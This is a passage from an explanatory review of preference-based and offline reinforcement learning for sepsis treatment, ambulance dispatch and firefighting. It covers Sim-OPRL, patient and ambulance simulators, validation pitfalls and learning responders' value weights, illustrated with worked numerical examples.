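Sim-OPRL treats a policy as worth asking about if any plausible reward makes it the best one. This is optimism in the technical sense, and it costs little, because a wrong guess about the reward wastes one question and the expert's answer corrects it. A preference can't correct a wrong guess about what a drug does. Sim-OPRL is therefore pessimistic about dynamics and lowers the reward of each step by a multiple $\lambda_T$ of

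$$u_T(s,a) = R_{\max} \cdot \max_{j,k}\ \big\lVert \hat{P}_j(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat{P}_k(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\rVert_1$$

where $\hat{P}_j$ is one dynamics model's prediction of the next state, and the double bars add up the differences in probability over all possible next states.

In the invented record, let a good course be worth 1 and a bad one 0. Suppose the dynamics models' predicted chances of a good course for severe patients on the early vasopressor range from 47% to 53%. The predictions differ by up to 0.06 on each of the two outcomes, so with $\lambda_T = 1$ the penalty is 0.12 and the low estimate is $0.50 - 0.12 = 0.38$. No severe patient received the high dose, so the predictions for it might range from 50% to 90%. The penalty is then 0.80 and the low estimate is $0.70 - 0.80 = -0.10$.

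No candidate policy will give severe patients the high dose, so the expert will never see a generated severe patient who received it. This is sensible, because the record contains no such patients and the model's prediction would be close to a guess. But the gap in the record remains, since Sim-OPRL extends the expert's judgement to new sequences of familiar steps and mostly avoids unfamiliar treatments.

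Pace and colleagues tested these choices on a small artificial task with five states. Performance fell when they removed the pessimism about dynamics from the final policy. It also fell when they removed it only from the generated trajectories, because they then asked about situations that the dynamics models predicted badly. Picking the most informative pair of policies worked better than picking any two candidates. They set the penalty weights by hand. In the smallest tasks, the weights were 0.5 for dynamics and 0.1 for reward, and in the sepsis task both were 1.

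### What the bound gains

Pace and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, for queries drawn from records and for generated ones. With logarithmic factors collected in $L_T$ and $L_R$, the two bounds are:

$$\text{records:}\quad H R_{\max} C_T \sqrt{\frac{L_T}{N_o}} \;+\; 2\,\alpha\,\kappa\, C_R \sqrt{\frac{L_R}{N_p}}$$

$$\text{generated:}\quad H R_{\max} C_T \sqrt{\frac{L_T}{N_o}} \;+\; 2\,\kappa \sqrt{\frac{L_R}{N_p}}$$

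| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $H$ | Steps in a trajectory |
| $R_{\max}$ | Highest possible total reward |
| $C_T$ | How thinly the record covers what the best policy would do, for learning dynamics |
| $N_o$ | Recorded steps |
| $L_T$, $L_R$ | How varied the candidate dynamics and rewards are, and how certain the guarantee has to be |
| $\alpha$ | The saving from choosing uncertain pairs (1 means no saving) |
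| $\kappa$ | How little a nearly unanimous label reveals about the size of a gap in reward |
| $C_R$ | How much less certain the reward models are about the best policy's trajectories than about recorded pairs |
| $N_p$ | Labelled pairs |

Both bounds have the same dynamics term. The second has no reward-coverage factor $C_R$ because the compared trajectories come from policies that might be best, so experts label the trajectories on which the learned reward has to be accurate. This could be a large gain, since whole trajectories are much harder to cover than single steps.

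In the five-state task, every recorded trajectory passes through a state with a negative reward, so the penalty nearly cancels out when an expert compares two of them. A trajectory generated from the learned model can avoid that state, and comparing it once with a trajectory that visits the state reveals the penalty.

But the reward term in the second bound covers only predicted trajectories. Any gap between a predicted patient and a real one belongs to the dynamics term, which labels don't reduce. If $\epsilon_T$ is the loss from the dynamics alone, the number of labels needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2$. With a target of 20 points, if the dynamics account for 5 points of loss, the remaining margin is 15. If they account for 15, the margin is 5 and the method needs nine times as many labels. If they account for 20 or more,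 the bound gives no guarantee for any number of labels.

Knowing the reward exactly wouldn't reduce this loss. In an example from the paper, one action leads to the good state 80% of the time and another 40%. The learned model estimates 50% for both, with an uncertainty of 40 points for the better action and 10 for the worse. Subtracting the uncertainty gives low estimates of 10% and 40%, so a planner that uses them picks the worse action even with the true reward.

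The proof makes the same assumptions as FREEHAND, which must now hold for labels on generated patients. One is that the compared pairs are independent samples, even though Sim-OPRL chooses each pair based on earlier answers.

### How many labels the experiments needed

Pace and colleagues measured how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the optimal score of 100. The online method in the last column generates its comparisons and learns the dynamics in the true environment.

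| Task | Random recorded pairs | OPRL | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five states | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

On the sepsis task, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many labels as OPRL, and three times as many as the online method. At an assumed two minutes per comparison, a clinician would need seven and a half hours to provide the 225 labels for Sim-OPRL and more than 21 hours to provide the 642 for OPRL, a difference that might decide whether a study goes ahead.

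The advantage is smaller on the grid, the rooms and the robot, where Sim-OPRL needed 23% to 30% fewer labels than OPRL. The comparison may also slightly overstate the advantage, because OPRL chose each question from only 45 candidate pairs, rather than from the whole record, to save computing time. With 30 labels each on the running robot, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and OPRL 47 when the data came from random behaviour, a difference well within the margin of error. The scores were 69 and 63 with data from a moderately good policy, and 80 and 72 when the data also included expert behaviour.

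Better data also reduced the number of labels required. To reach the 20-point target on the robot, Sim-OPRL needed 50 labels with random data, 36 with the moderately good data and 30 with the mixture. In the five-state task, more recorded trajectories meant fewer labels, as the bound predicts. Data from perfect behaviour was less useful, though, because every trajectory followed the same path and there were no others to compare it with. Medical data could have the same problem if a ward treats all its patients by one protocol, because even if the protocol is good, the records contain little evidence of what another treatment would do.

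The sepsis dataset was large by medical standards. It contained 10,000 simulated patients, treated by a nearly optimal policy with some random deviations. The simulator represents each patient by a few vital signs, and the policy can switch each of three treatments on or off.

A program, rather than a clinician, supplied every label from the task's true reward, which in the sepsis simulation is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. A hospital could write that reward down directly and skip the 225 comparisons. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how efficiently Sim-OPRL chooses comparisons, but it doesn't test whether clinicians' answers would lead to a useful reward. Because two survivors tie under this reward, many pairs probably gave the models no information, which may be why this task needed hundreds of labels.

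For the sepsis task, Sim-OPRL collected labels in batches of 100, so an expert could label one batch in a sitting and return after the models had been refitted. This would at least spare clinicians the wait between questions that ruled out live selection in OPRL's pilot study. But with batches this large, 225 labels allow little more than two rounds of learning from the answers.

### When the predicted patient is wrong

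Pace and colleagues point out that generated patients suit a field with restricted access to records, since the experts never have to see a real chart. This is a practical advantage as long as someone checks that the model doesn't reproduce the details of an unusual patient.

The labelling program scored a predicted patient exactly as it would have scored a real one, but a clinician might not. Suppose the learned model predicts that a severe patient's blood pressure returns to normal within minutes and needs no further treatment. A clinician may prefer this course because the patient does well, or reject it because it couldn't happen, and the label doesn't record the reason. *RENEW* describes the same problem in a maze, where a faulty model lets one route pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. Someone asked which route is better may well choose the short one, and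 the label then reinforces the model's mistake.

A clinician might notice an impossible patient, but a predicted course can also look normal and be wrong about what the treatment causes. In the version of the invented record with unrecorded frailty, a dynamics model would predict a good course for 50% of severe patients on the early vasopressor and 40% on fluids. If all 250 severe patients received the same treatment, 44% would actually have a good course on the vasopressor and 49% on fluids.

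Suppose an expert compares pairs of predicted patients, one on each treatment, and always prefers the good course. Leaving out ties, the vasopressor wins 60% of the comparisons, whereas fluids would win 55% if the predictions were correct. The expert makes no mistake in either case. Penalizing disagreement among the dynamics models doesn't help much, because they all learn from the same record.

A reward model that scores actions will carry this error into the reward, crediting the vasopressor with recoveries it wouldn't have produced. If the reward model scores only what happens to the patient, it can still learn correctly that recovery is better than lasting harm, and the error stays in the dynamics model, where better data could later correct it. For generated patients, this seems a strong reason to hide the treatments from the experts and leave them out of the reward, although the predicted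 course then has to include side effects.

In the doctoral thesis *Predictions, Policies, Rewards*, which includes Sim-OPRL, Pace (2025) identifies hidden confounding as an open problem for both preference models and policies. Pace develops a safeguard against it for offline reinforcement learning in another chapter, but doesn't combine the safeguard with Sim-OPRL or apply Sim-OPRL to intensive care.

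### Asking which course is more realistic

Pace also suggests asking experts which of two trajectories is more likely, so that their answers improve the dynamics model. *RENEW* puts a version of this idea into practice. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the total reward with the log-probability that the dynamics model assigns to the trajectory:

$$\ell(\tau) = \sum_t \log \hat{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

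If the model makes one trajectory three times as probable as the other, the formula gives a 75% chance that a person will call it more realistic. When people keep choosing the other trajectory, fitting the model to their labels makes that trajectory's transitions more probable.

Each expert label carries little information about a whole dynamics model. Learning a model from scratch took about a million labels to match what 1,000 recorded transitions provide. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. With 1,600 labels on a ten-by-ten maze, the share of correctly predicted moves rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when the questions concentrated on places where the model's predictions were uncertain, and to 93.2% when they didn't. In a box-pushing puzzle, questions about random places made the model worse.

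A program that knew the true outcome gave all these answers. People may do nearly as well with walls, since everyone knows that walls are solid, and *RENEW* targets only such gross violations. Clinicians could probably catch the physiological equivalent, such as a kidney that recovers overnight. They are much less likely to be able to tell a 44% success rate from a 50% one by looking at pairs of patients, and confounding produces that kind of error. Their sense of what is likely also comes from patients whom doctors chose to treat in particular ways.

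### People judging generated clips

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collected labels from people for a car-racing game. They argue that a program couldn't replace the human labeller because the game's own reward applies to real game states, not to the images that a learned model produces.

The DROPJ method fits a dynamics model to recorded drives (600 in the basic game). A person then drives inside the learned model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. These drives replace the search for informative trajectories. An earlier method generated its clips by optimisation, which took over three minutes of computing per clip, or about four hours for its best result, while the labeller waited.

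The person next judges 500 random pairs of clips from these drives, which takes about 66 minutes. They say whether each clip is safe, and pick the one they prefer only if both are safe. If only one clip is safe, it counts as certain to be preferred. A choice between two safe clips counts as only 75% certain, so safety has more influence on the fitted reward. In ten test drives, the car spent less time on the grass than with plain preferences. It also collected fewer points than with plain preferences that allowed ties.

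The learned reward remained useful even with a surprisingly poor dynamics model. When trained on 25 recorded drives instead of 600, the model could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car still mostly kept to the road. With 10 drives, it could no longer plan. This may be because the reward depended on a simple visual cue. The car drove reasonably well when only the road or only the grass changed colour, but much worse when both did, so the reward probably relied on grey for road and green for grass. A reward for treating patients is unlikely to have such a simple cue.

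Label errors did much more harm when a pair included an unsafe clip. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car drove only slightly worse, but the method broke down when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip. Clinicians would rarely mislabel a death, but if the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a patient lives, even a careful clinician will give the wrong answer about the treatment, and this happens in the pairs where errors do the most harm.

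Clinicians could adapt the driving step by choosing treatments for the generated patients themselves, which might produce more plausible trajectories than a half-trained policy. They would presumably choose familiar treatments, though, and any unfamiliar ones would rely on the parts of the model with the least data. Kazantzidis and colleagues could check the result by running the car in the actual game, and they asked for the data to include recordings of past failures from the start. Hospital records also contain failures, but only from treatments doctors were willing to give.

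## Simulators of patients and emergency services

A simulator can generate trajectories for treatments that no doctor has given, because its builders decide what follows each action, whereas a learned dynamics model infers this from logged data. Experts can compare any of these trajectories, and a policy can then train by trial and error on the reward learned from their comparisons, without putting patients at risk. But where records don't show a treatment's effects, the builders have to assume them, and the policy trains on those assumptions in the same way as on effects that were observed.

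### A sepsis patient with eight variables

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses a small sepsis simulator with 1,440 possible patient states. Each state consists of heart rate and blood pressure (each low, normal or high), oxygen (low or normal), glucose (five levels), whether the patient has diabetes, and which of three treatments are on (antibiotics, a vasopressor and mechanical ventilation). At each step, the policy switches each treatment on or off, so it has eight possible actions.

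Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the transition probabilities for a revised version:

| Treatment | While it is on | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | High heart rate becomes normal (50%); high blood pressure becomes normal (50%) | Normal heart rate becomes high (10%); normal blood pressure becomes high (50%) |
| Ventilation | Low oxygen becomes normal (70%) | Normal oxygen becomes low (10%) |
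| Vasopressor, no diabetes | Low blood pressure becomes normal (70%); normal becomes high (70%) | Normal blood pressure becomes low (10%); high becomes normal (10%) |
| Vasopressor, diabetes | Low blood pressure becomes normal (50%) or high (40%); normal becomes high (90%); glucose rises a level (50%) | Normal blood pressure becomes low (5%); high becomes normal (5%) |

Vital signs that no treatment is affecting can also drift by one level. If a patient without diabetes has low blood pressure and a high heart rate, antibiotics and a vasopressor have a $0.7 \times 0.5 = 35\%$ chance of returning both to normal in one step. For a patient with diabetes the chance is 25%, and the vasopressor may push blood pressure and glucose too high.

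The reward is +1 if the patient leaves hospital, which requires four normal vital signs and no ongoing treatment. It is −1 if the patient dies, which happens when at least three vital signs are abnormal. Oberst and Sontag stop the simulation after 20 steps and give a reward of 0 if neither has happened.

One in five simulated patients has diabetes. In the main experiment, a nearly optimal behaviour policy had access to the full patient state, including diabetes and glucose, but Oberst and Sontag removed both from the records to introduce confounding. They fitted a dynamics model to 1,000 of these trajectories and trained a new policy on it. Over 100 repetitions, the fitted model predicted an average reward of 0.81 for the new policy, but the policy averaged −0.27 when run in the simulator, meaning that deaths outnumbered discharges by 27 per 100 patients. The behaviour policy averaged 0.31.

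The missing variables explain only part of the gap between the predicted and real results. Even with diabetes and glucose back in the records, the prediction was 0.58 and the real result was −0.19. The remaining gap is probably due in part to the sample size, since 1,000 trajectories are too few for so many states. Oberst and Sontag say the causes are difficult to separate.

In this experiment the simulator stands in for the hospital, and that may be its best use, because nobody could have run the bad policy on real patients to discover the error. The simulator is much less useful for learning how to treat sepsis, and Tang and Wiens describe it as "crudely modeled". Its state has no variable for the infection, so antibiotics only change heart rate and blood pressure. It also has no fluids or doses, so researchers can't use it to compare fluids with an early vasopressor. Oberst and Sontag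 collect suggestions for making it more realistic in a second version of their public code, *gumbel max scm*.

A simulator can also take its transitions from real records. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) does this with 25 possible treatments and a reward of 1 for survival. In the simulator, choosing treatments at random gives 78% survival, and the best possible policy gives 88%. Random treatment would probably do more harm than this in a real intensive-care unit. The simulator may understate the harm because doctors rarely give treatments they expect to be harmful, so the records contain little evidence of it. Any confounding in the records also carries over to the transitions.

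### One call through an ambulance simulator

Ambulance simulators are usually *discrete-event* simulators, which jump straight from one event to the next, such as from a new call to an ambulance becoming free. Kong, Paz and Gao (2022), in *EMS Operations Management*, describe a typical design that models the city as a network of neighbourhoods, ambulance bases and hospitals joined by roads.

A call begins with a random draw. The simulator needs a rate of calls for each neighbourhood and time of day, and one way to get it is to share out the city's total:

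$$D_u^i = D_i \cdot \frac{w_u^i}{\sum_v w_v^i}$$

Here $D_i$ is the number of calls in the city during period $i$, and $w_u^i$ is the weight of neighbourhood $u$. If the city gets 40 calls in a six-hour morning and an office district has a weight of 3 out of a total of 20, the district gets 6 calls, or one an hour. The program also draws each call's urgency.

Next, the policy under test picks an ambulance. The most common rule sends one from the closest base. Another rule sends one from the base with the most ambulances to spare, among those close enough for an ambulance to arrive in time. A third makes less urgent calls wait when few ambulances are free.

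The simulator then computes the ambulance's travel time to the scene from the distance and average speed on each road. It also draws the time the crew needs with the patient at random, usually from a distribution that depends on urgency. If the patient needs a hospital, a second rule selects one, for example the closest or the one with the shortest queue. The crew hands over the patient and may have to clean the ambulance. A third rule then sends the ambulance to its home base, the closest base or an area with too little cover, unless another call is waiting.

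Some of these parts are easier to get from records than others. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* used Rio de Janeiro's emergency calls from January 2016 to February 2018 to fit the rate of each type of call for every half hour of the week. It also used the locations of the city's stations and hospitals, and calculated travel times either from a map or by assuming that ambulances travel in straight lines at a constant 60 km/h. Hospital delays are often left out because, as Kong and colleagues point out, many models assume that the chosen hospital always has room. In practice, hospitals turn ambulances away, which keeps the crews busy for longer.

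The reward in the Rio simulator is a penalty that the researchers set by hand. A minute of delay is penalised four times as heavily for an urgent call as for a less urgent one, and sending a basic ambulance to a patient who should have an advanced one adds 6,000. If the times are in seconds, that 6,000 equals 25 extra minutes of waiting on an urgent call, or 100 on a less urgent one. These numbers are value judgements, and preference labels could replace them.

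### What simulation has found about dispatch

The Rio paper introduces a measure of preparedness, meaning how well each station could answer future calls. The dispatch policy minimises the sum of a term for the current response, a penalty for calls left waiting, and a weighted penalty for future shortages. It estimates shortages by modelling each station as a random process in which ambulances become busy and free again.

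Suppose a station gets one call every two hours and each call takes an hour. With one ambulance, the station has none available 33% of the time. With two, this falls to 8%, and with three, to about 1%. A newly free ambulance therefore does more good at a station that has one ambulance than at a similar station that has two.

The paper compares this policy with nine others from the literature. With straight-line travel and a rectangular grid, it had the lowest average cost at every fleet size except 12 ambulances, where an older method was slightly better. With travel along real streets, it still had the lowest average cost in most cases, but it did relatively badly when ambulances were scarce. The paper attributes this to the measure treating each station as independent, whereas stations in a small fleet often have to cover for one another.

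The new policy's response times were among the best, but this may not mean more patients would survive. The paper notes that faster responses clearly improve survival after cardiac arrest, while studies of other emergencies often find no significant relationship. Its results therefore "serve as examples only".

Patel (2025) found almost the opposite pattern in a Princeton University thesis, *Optimizing Ambulance Dispatch and Relocation*. Patel used reinforcement learning to train policies in a simulator with the town's real road network and artificial calls. The policies matched or beat the simple baselines when the fleet was small but did worse when it was large. This shortfall appeared in the kind of simulator they were trained for, so a gap between simulation and reality did not cause it. Unlimited safe exploration does not guarantee a good policy, and a hospital or ambulance service should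 at least check that a learned policy beats a simple rule in simulation.

Most studies use sending the closest free ambulance as the baseline for a new policy, but real dispatchers don't always do that. *Improving Ambulance Dispatching with Machine Learning and Simulation* (Theeuwes, van Houtum and Zhang, 2021) fits a decision tree, which predicts a choice through a series of simple questions, to the past decisions of dispatchers in one Dutch region. It runs the fitted policy in a discrete-event simulator and then adds two changes, called redispatching and re-evaluation. The share of highly urgent calls answered on time rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 8 in every 1,000. According to the study, the region would need seven more ambulance shifts a week to get the same improvement without these changes.

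This gain is modest but probably more believable than a large gain over a rule nobody follows. It still depends on how well the tree describes what dispatchers do. If they already change some assignments in ways the tree doesn't capture, the region already has part of the gain.

### Emergency calls between language models

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates emergency calls to an ambulance dispatcher, with one language model playing the caller and another the dispatcher. Each call starts from a patient profile in MIMIC-III, a database of American intensive-care records. The caller may be the patient, a relative, a bystander or someone who speaks little English. Samples from five real emergency calls help set the tone. At each turn, a classifier assigns the call to one of 32 types of complaint, and the program gives the dispatcher the matching protocol.

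Four physicians rated 100 simulated calls. The dispatcher contacted the right other services, such as the police, in 94% of them, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%, and gave advice in 91%. The physicians rated the number of questions less favorably, giving it a middling score in 37% of calls. All four rated the same 20 calls, and their agreement was substantial overall, but they differed significantly on whether the dispatcher had contacted the right services, so the 94% depends somewhat on who was rating.

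These results are good for the simulated dispatcher but weak evidence that the simulation is realistic. All seven questions on the physicians' form concern the dispatcher's performance, not whether the caller behaved like a real one. A dispatcher could score well because the simulated callers are unusually easy to talk to. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully reproduce the noise and extreme emotion of real calls, and that experienced paramedics and professional dispatchers should also have rated the calls. They also report response times, such as 1.8 seconds for life-threatening events, but calculate them from the number of utterances, so these figures don't measure the system's actual speed.

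### What a validation test can detect

One way to validate an ambulance simulator is to run it with the city's past dispatch rule and compare its response times with the recorded ones. This can reveal many errors, such as wrong call rates or travel speeds that are too high, but it tests the simulator only under past policies.

Suppose a river divides a city, and ambulances have always stayed on their own side. The average response takes 8 minutes, and two simulators both reproduce this exactly. Reaching a call across the bridge takes 12 minutes in the first simulator and 20 in the second. The records fit both because no ambulance has made that trip.

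Now a new policy sends an ambulance across the bridge for 20% of calls. This relieves the busier side, and the average for all other calls falls to 6 minutes. Both simulators scored perfectly on the validation test, but only the first predicts that the policy would help. Its predicted overall average is $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 12 = 7.2$ minutes, an improvement, while the second simulator's is $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 20 = 8.8$ minutes, which is worse than before.

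Someone could check the simulated travel time across the bridge by driving it. Where a direct check is impossible, predicting the effect of a past change is a stronger test of a simulator than matching past averages. If the city once opened a new station, the builders can fit the simulator to data from the years before and see whether it predicts response times afterwards. A sepsis simulator can be tested in the same way against a randomised trial. If it predicted far fewer deaths with early vasopressors, it would have disagreed with the trial by Peake and colleagues, in which survival was similar in both groups. Random assignment also removes the confounding that makes hospital records hard to use for such a test. But each test covers only the change that was made, so a good prediction for a new station is weak evidence that the simulator is right about the bridge.

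### A success rate that nobody has observed

The hypothetical record of 1,000 patients has the same kind of gap for severely ill patients on the high-dose vasopressor, and in this case no one can safely collect the missing data. A simulator that includes this treatment still needs a success rate for it.

Suppose the modeller looks at the early vasopressor, which worked for 95% of mild patients and 50% of severe ones, and assumes that the high dose loses just as much. It worked for all ten mild patients who received it, so the simulator uses

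$$1.00 - (0.95 - 0.50) = 0.55$$

An optimiser will give every severe patient the high dose, because the assumed success rate of 0.55 is higher than the 0.50 for the early vasopressor and the 0.40 for fluids. This happens even though the assumption looks careful, since it is based on data about a similar drug and lowers the success rate a lot. At 0.55, about 138 of the 250 severe patients would have a good course, compared with 125 on the early vasopressor. If the real rate is 0.30, only 75 will.

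The simulator passes any validation against the record because it can reproduce all five recorded success rates exactly, and the sixth never comes up under the doctors' policy. Preference labels don't help either, because experts can correctly prefer the good courses without noticing that the 0.55 is a guess.

### Trying several simulators

A natural remedy is to build several plausible simulators and keep only policies that do well in all of them. The two travel models in the Rio study are a simple version of this, and they did reveal a weakness with small fleets. For the high dose, five modellers might make these assumptions:

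| Assumption about the high dose | Success rate, severe cases | Best treatment, severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loses as many points as the early vasopressor | 0.55 | High dose |
| Loses as many points as fluids | 0.52 | High dose |
| Loses the same proportion as the early vasopressor | 0.53 | High dose |
| Works for only 88% of mild patients, then loses as many points as the early vasopressor | 0.43 | Early vasopressor |
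| Is dangerous for severe patients | 0.30 | Early vasopressor |

Someone who built only the first three simulators would find that they agree, because all three start from the perfect result in ten mild patients. If the true success rate in mild cases were 95%, the same as for the early vasopressor, ten successes out of ten would still happen 60% of the time. Given a 95% rate, the first simulator would rate the two treatments equal in severe cases.

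The choice of simulators can change which treatment ranks first. Averaged over the first four rows, the high dose ranks first with a success rate of 0.51. Including the fifth row lowers its average to 0.47, and the early vasopressor ranks first. Judging each treatment by its lowest success rate in any simulator also favours the early vasopressor, but then a single implausible simulator can rule out a good treatment. The same problem arises in choosing how pessimistic to be.

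Reporting the break-even point may be more useful. In this example, the high dose is the better choice only if it works for more than 50% of severe patients. Clinicians who know the drug can judge that claim more easily than they can judge a whole simulator. Their answer would still be an opinion, but everyone could see that the recommendation depends on it.

A stricter approach is to make the policy avoid unrecorded actions. Oberst and Sontag had the fitted model treat every action missing from a state's records as fatal, and confirmed that the resulting policy never took one. Like other forms of pessimism, this rules out any better treatment that doctors haven't tried. It also didn't make the policy safe, since this was the policy that scored −0.27. Its mistakes involved recorded actions in states that looked the same as others but were different.

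Oberst and Sontag propose that clinicians review individual cases. For each recorded patient, a program estimates what would have happened under the new policy if the patient's luck had been the same. In about 10% of the trajectories, the patient died but the fitted model predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them. A clinician can check such a prediction against the full chart, which may contain information the model lacked. In their example, the new policy stops all treatment while the patient's glucose is dangerously low. The model predicts a quick discharge because the vital signs available to it are normal.

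This kind of review can catch a missing variable, and it directs scarce clinical time to the boldest predictions. But many assumptions about luck fit the same data and give different answers for the same patient, so the cases the program selects depend partly on which assumption it uses. The review also helps less with an untried treatment. If a simulator predicts that the high dose would have saved a severe patient who died on the early vasopressor, the chart may show that the patient was frail, but it can't show how they would have responded to the high dose.

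## Learning the values of emergency responders in simulation

Experts who watch the same simulated fire may prefer different responses. One may care most about getting people out quickly, another about preventing firefighter deaths. A single learned reward mixes these goals into one number, so it can't show why anyone preferred one response to another. The alternative is to learn a separate reward for each goal, or *value*, and then how much each person cares about each one.

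In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn the values of one simulated firefighter at a time. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend this to a group of simulated firefighters who disagree. The researchers chose the firefighters' values in both studies, so they could compare the learned values with the true ones.

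### Two values in a burning building

The simulated firefighter works in a high-rise. The state records the fire's severity (five levels, from none to severe), the number of people inside, whether the equipment is ready, whether the firefighter knows the building well, and whether the firefighter is injured. That makes 400 possible states. The version for single firefighters adds floors, which brings the total to 1,200.

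At each step the firefighter can evacuate occupants, contain the fire, suppress it aggressively, prepare equipment or gather information. Containing the fire lowers it by one level, and aggressive suppression lowers it by two. But suppressing a high or severe fire causes an injury if the firefighter lacks either the equipment or the knowledge.

The two values are *professionalism*, which means following good firefighting practice, and *proximity*, which means saving lives at all costs. A *grounding* defines how far each action serves each value. Here it consists of two reward functions, both running from −1 to 1. A *value system* is a person's ranking of whole courses of events, and both studies assume that two weights, adding up to 1, can reproduce it:

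$$R_j(s,a) = w_{\text{prof}}\,R_{\text{prof}}(s,a) + w_{\text{prox}}\,R_{\text{prox}}(s,a)$$

Suppose the fire is severe, people are inside, the equipment is ready and the firefighter knows the building. The first three columns below come from the grounding in the single-firefighter study. The last two show the combined reward for a firefighter who weights professionalism at 0.2 and for one who weights it at 0.9.

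| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Suppress aggressively | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

The first firefighter evacuates and the second contains the fire. They agree on what each action achieves and differ only in how they weight their values. Evacuation ranks first when the weight on professionalism is below 0.5, aggressive suppression when it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and containment when it is above 0.6.

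These scores cover a single action, but a policy collects reward over the whole incident, where professionalism and proximity conflict less. Suppose one evacuation would empty the building. Evacuating first and then containing the fire in four steps earns $0.1 + 4 \times 0.8 = 3.3$ for professionalism and $1.0 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ for proximity. Containing the fire first and evacuating last earns 4.1 for professionalism, because evacuation counts as more professional once the fire is out, and the same 1.8 for proximity. Even the firefighter with a weight of 0.2 therefore gets a higher total reward by evacuating last.

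That plan would be terrible in a real building, but it works in the simulation because, under the published rules, fires never grow by themselves and waiting never harms an occupant. The simulation therefore leaves out time pressure, which is much of what makes the real choice hard.

### Learning the grounding from graded comparisons

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the reward for each value separately, by comparing pairs of trajectories on that value alone. For professionalism, each comparison grades how much more professional one trajectory is than the other, regardless of which is better overall. The grade is a number between 0 and 1, calculated by putting the two trajectories' totals on that value into the Bradley-Terry formula. It is used as an exact label, not as the probability of a particular answer. A label of 0.88 means that the first trajectory's total is higher by 2.

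The grades matter because the two rewards must be on comparable scales to be weighed against each other. Suppose the learned professionalism reward ranks every action correctly but is twice as large as it should be. A firefighter with a weight of 0.4 on professionalism should evacuate in the situation above, with a combined reward of 0.64. With the doubled reward, evacuation scores 0.68 and aggressive suppression scores 0.78, so the firefighter is wrongly predicted to choose suppression even though each reward ranks the actions correctly.

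Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that exact grades determine each trajectory's total reward up to a constant, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories. If the reward is also a weighted sum of $p$ known features, comparisons among $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories can be enough to determine it completely. The firefighting rewards are not such sums, because the same action can be good or useless depending on the state. The experiment used 10,000 pairs, which would take an expert more than 330 hours to grade at two minutes per pair.

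An expert could not produce such exact grades either. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having people rate each trajectory on a fixed scale and putting the ratings into the formula. This assumes that one point on the scale equals one unit of reward, and that a point someone gives for professionalism is worth as much as a point they give for proximity.

With exact grades, the learned grounding was accurate. The two learned rewards were combined using six different sets of weights to predict which of two random trajectories each set would favour, and between 98.7% and 99.5% of the predictions were right. The neural network's output was limited to between −1 and 1, exactly the range of the true rewards, which made the scale somewhat easier to learn.

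### Learning the weights from behaviour

The single-firefighter study doesn't learn the weights from comparisons. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the reward that would explain how somebody behaves:

1. Start with arbitrary weights.
2. Compute the policy of a firefighter who has those weights and usually, but not always, picks the better action.
3. Compare how often this policy takes each action in each state with how often the observed firefighter does.
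4. Change the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

With the learned grounding, every recovered weight was within 0.002 of its true value. For example, the estimates for a firefighter with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 were 0.601 and 0.401. The complete model correctly predicted more than 99% of preferences between random trajectories.

But the conditions were ideal. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the action frequencies directly from the artificial firefighter's policy, whereas a fire service would have to estimate them from a limited number of incidents. The artificial firefighter also deviated randomly in exactly the way that step 2 assumes.

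The study's other test, on route choice in a road network based on Shanghai's, shows that the method can recover the wrong weights even under these conditions. The artificial drivers chose routes by weighting sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver's weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the method recovered 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The learned policy still chose the same routes, because roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same choices. The error would matter if the driver moved to a city where the fast roads use more fuel.

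Emergency records could have the same problem. If following good practice and saving lives nearly always call for the same action, a firefighter's behaviour reveals little about which one they care about. The rare incidents where they conflict would reveal much more, and those are also the incidents where weighting the two wrongly does harm.

### Groups with different weights

When they study groups, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn both the grounding and the weights from comparisons. For each pair of trajectories, a firefighter chooses which is more professional, which does more for proximity, and which is better overall, with ties allowed.

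The third answer provides the information about weights. Suppose one trajectory is 2 points better on professionalism and 1 point worse on proximity. If professionalism has weight $w$ and proximity has weight $1-w$, the trajectory's overall lead is $2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 40% chance that the firefighter with a weight of 0.2 on professionalism prefers it, and an 85% chance for the one with 0.9. A few dozen such answers would distinguish the two firefighters fairly well.

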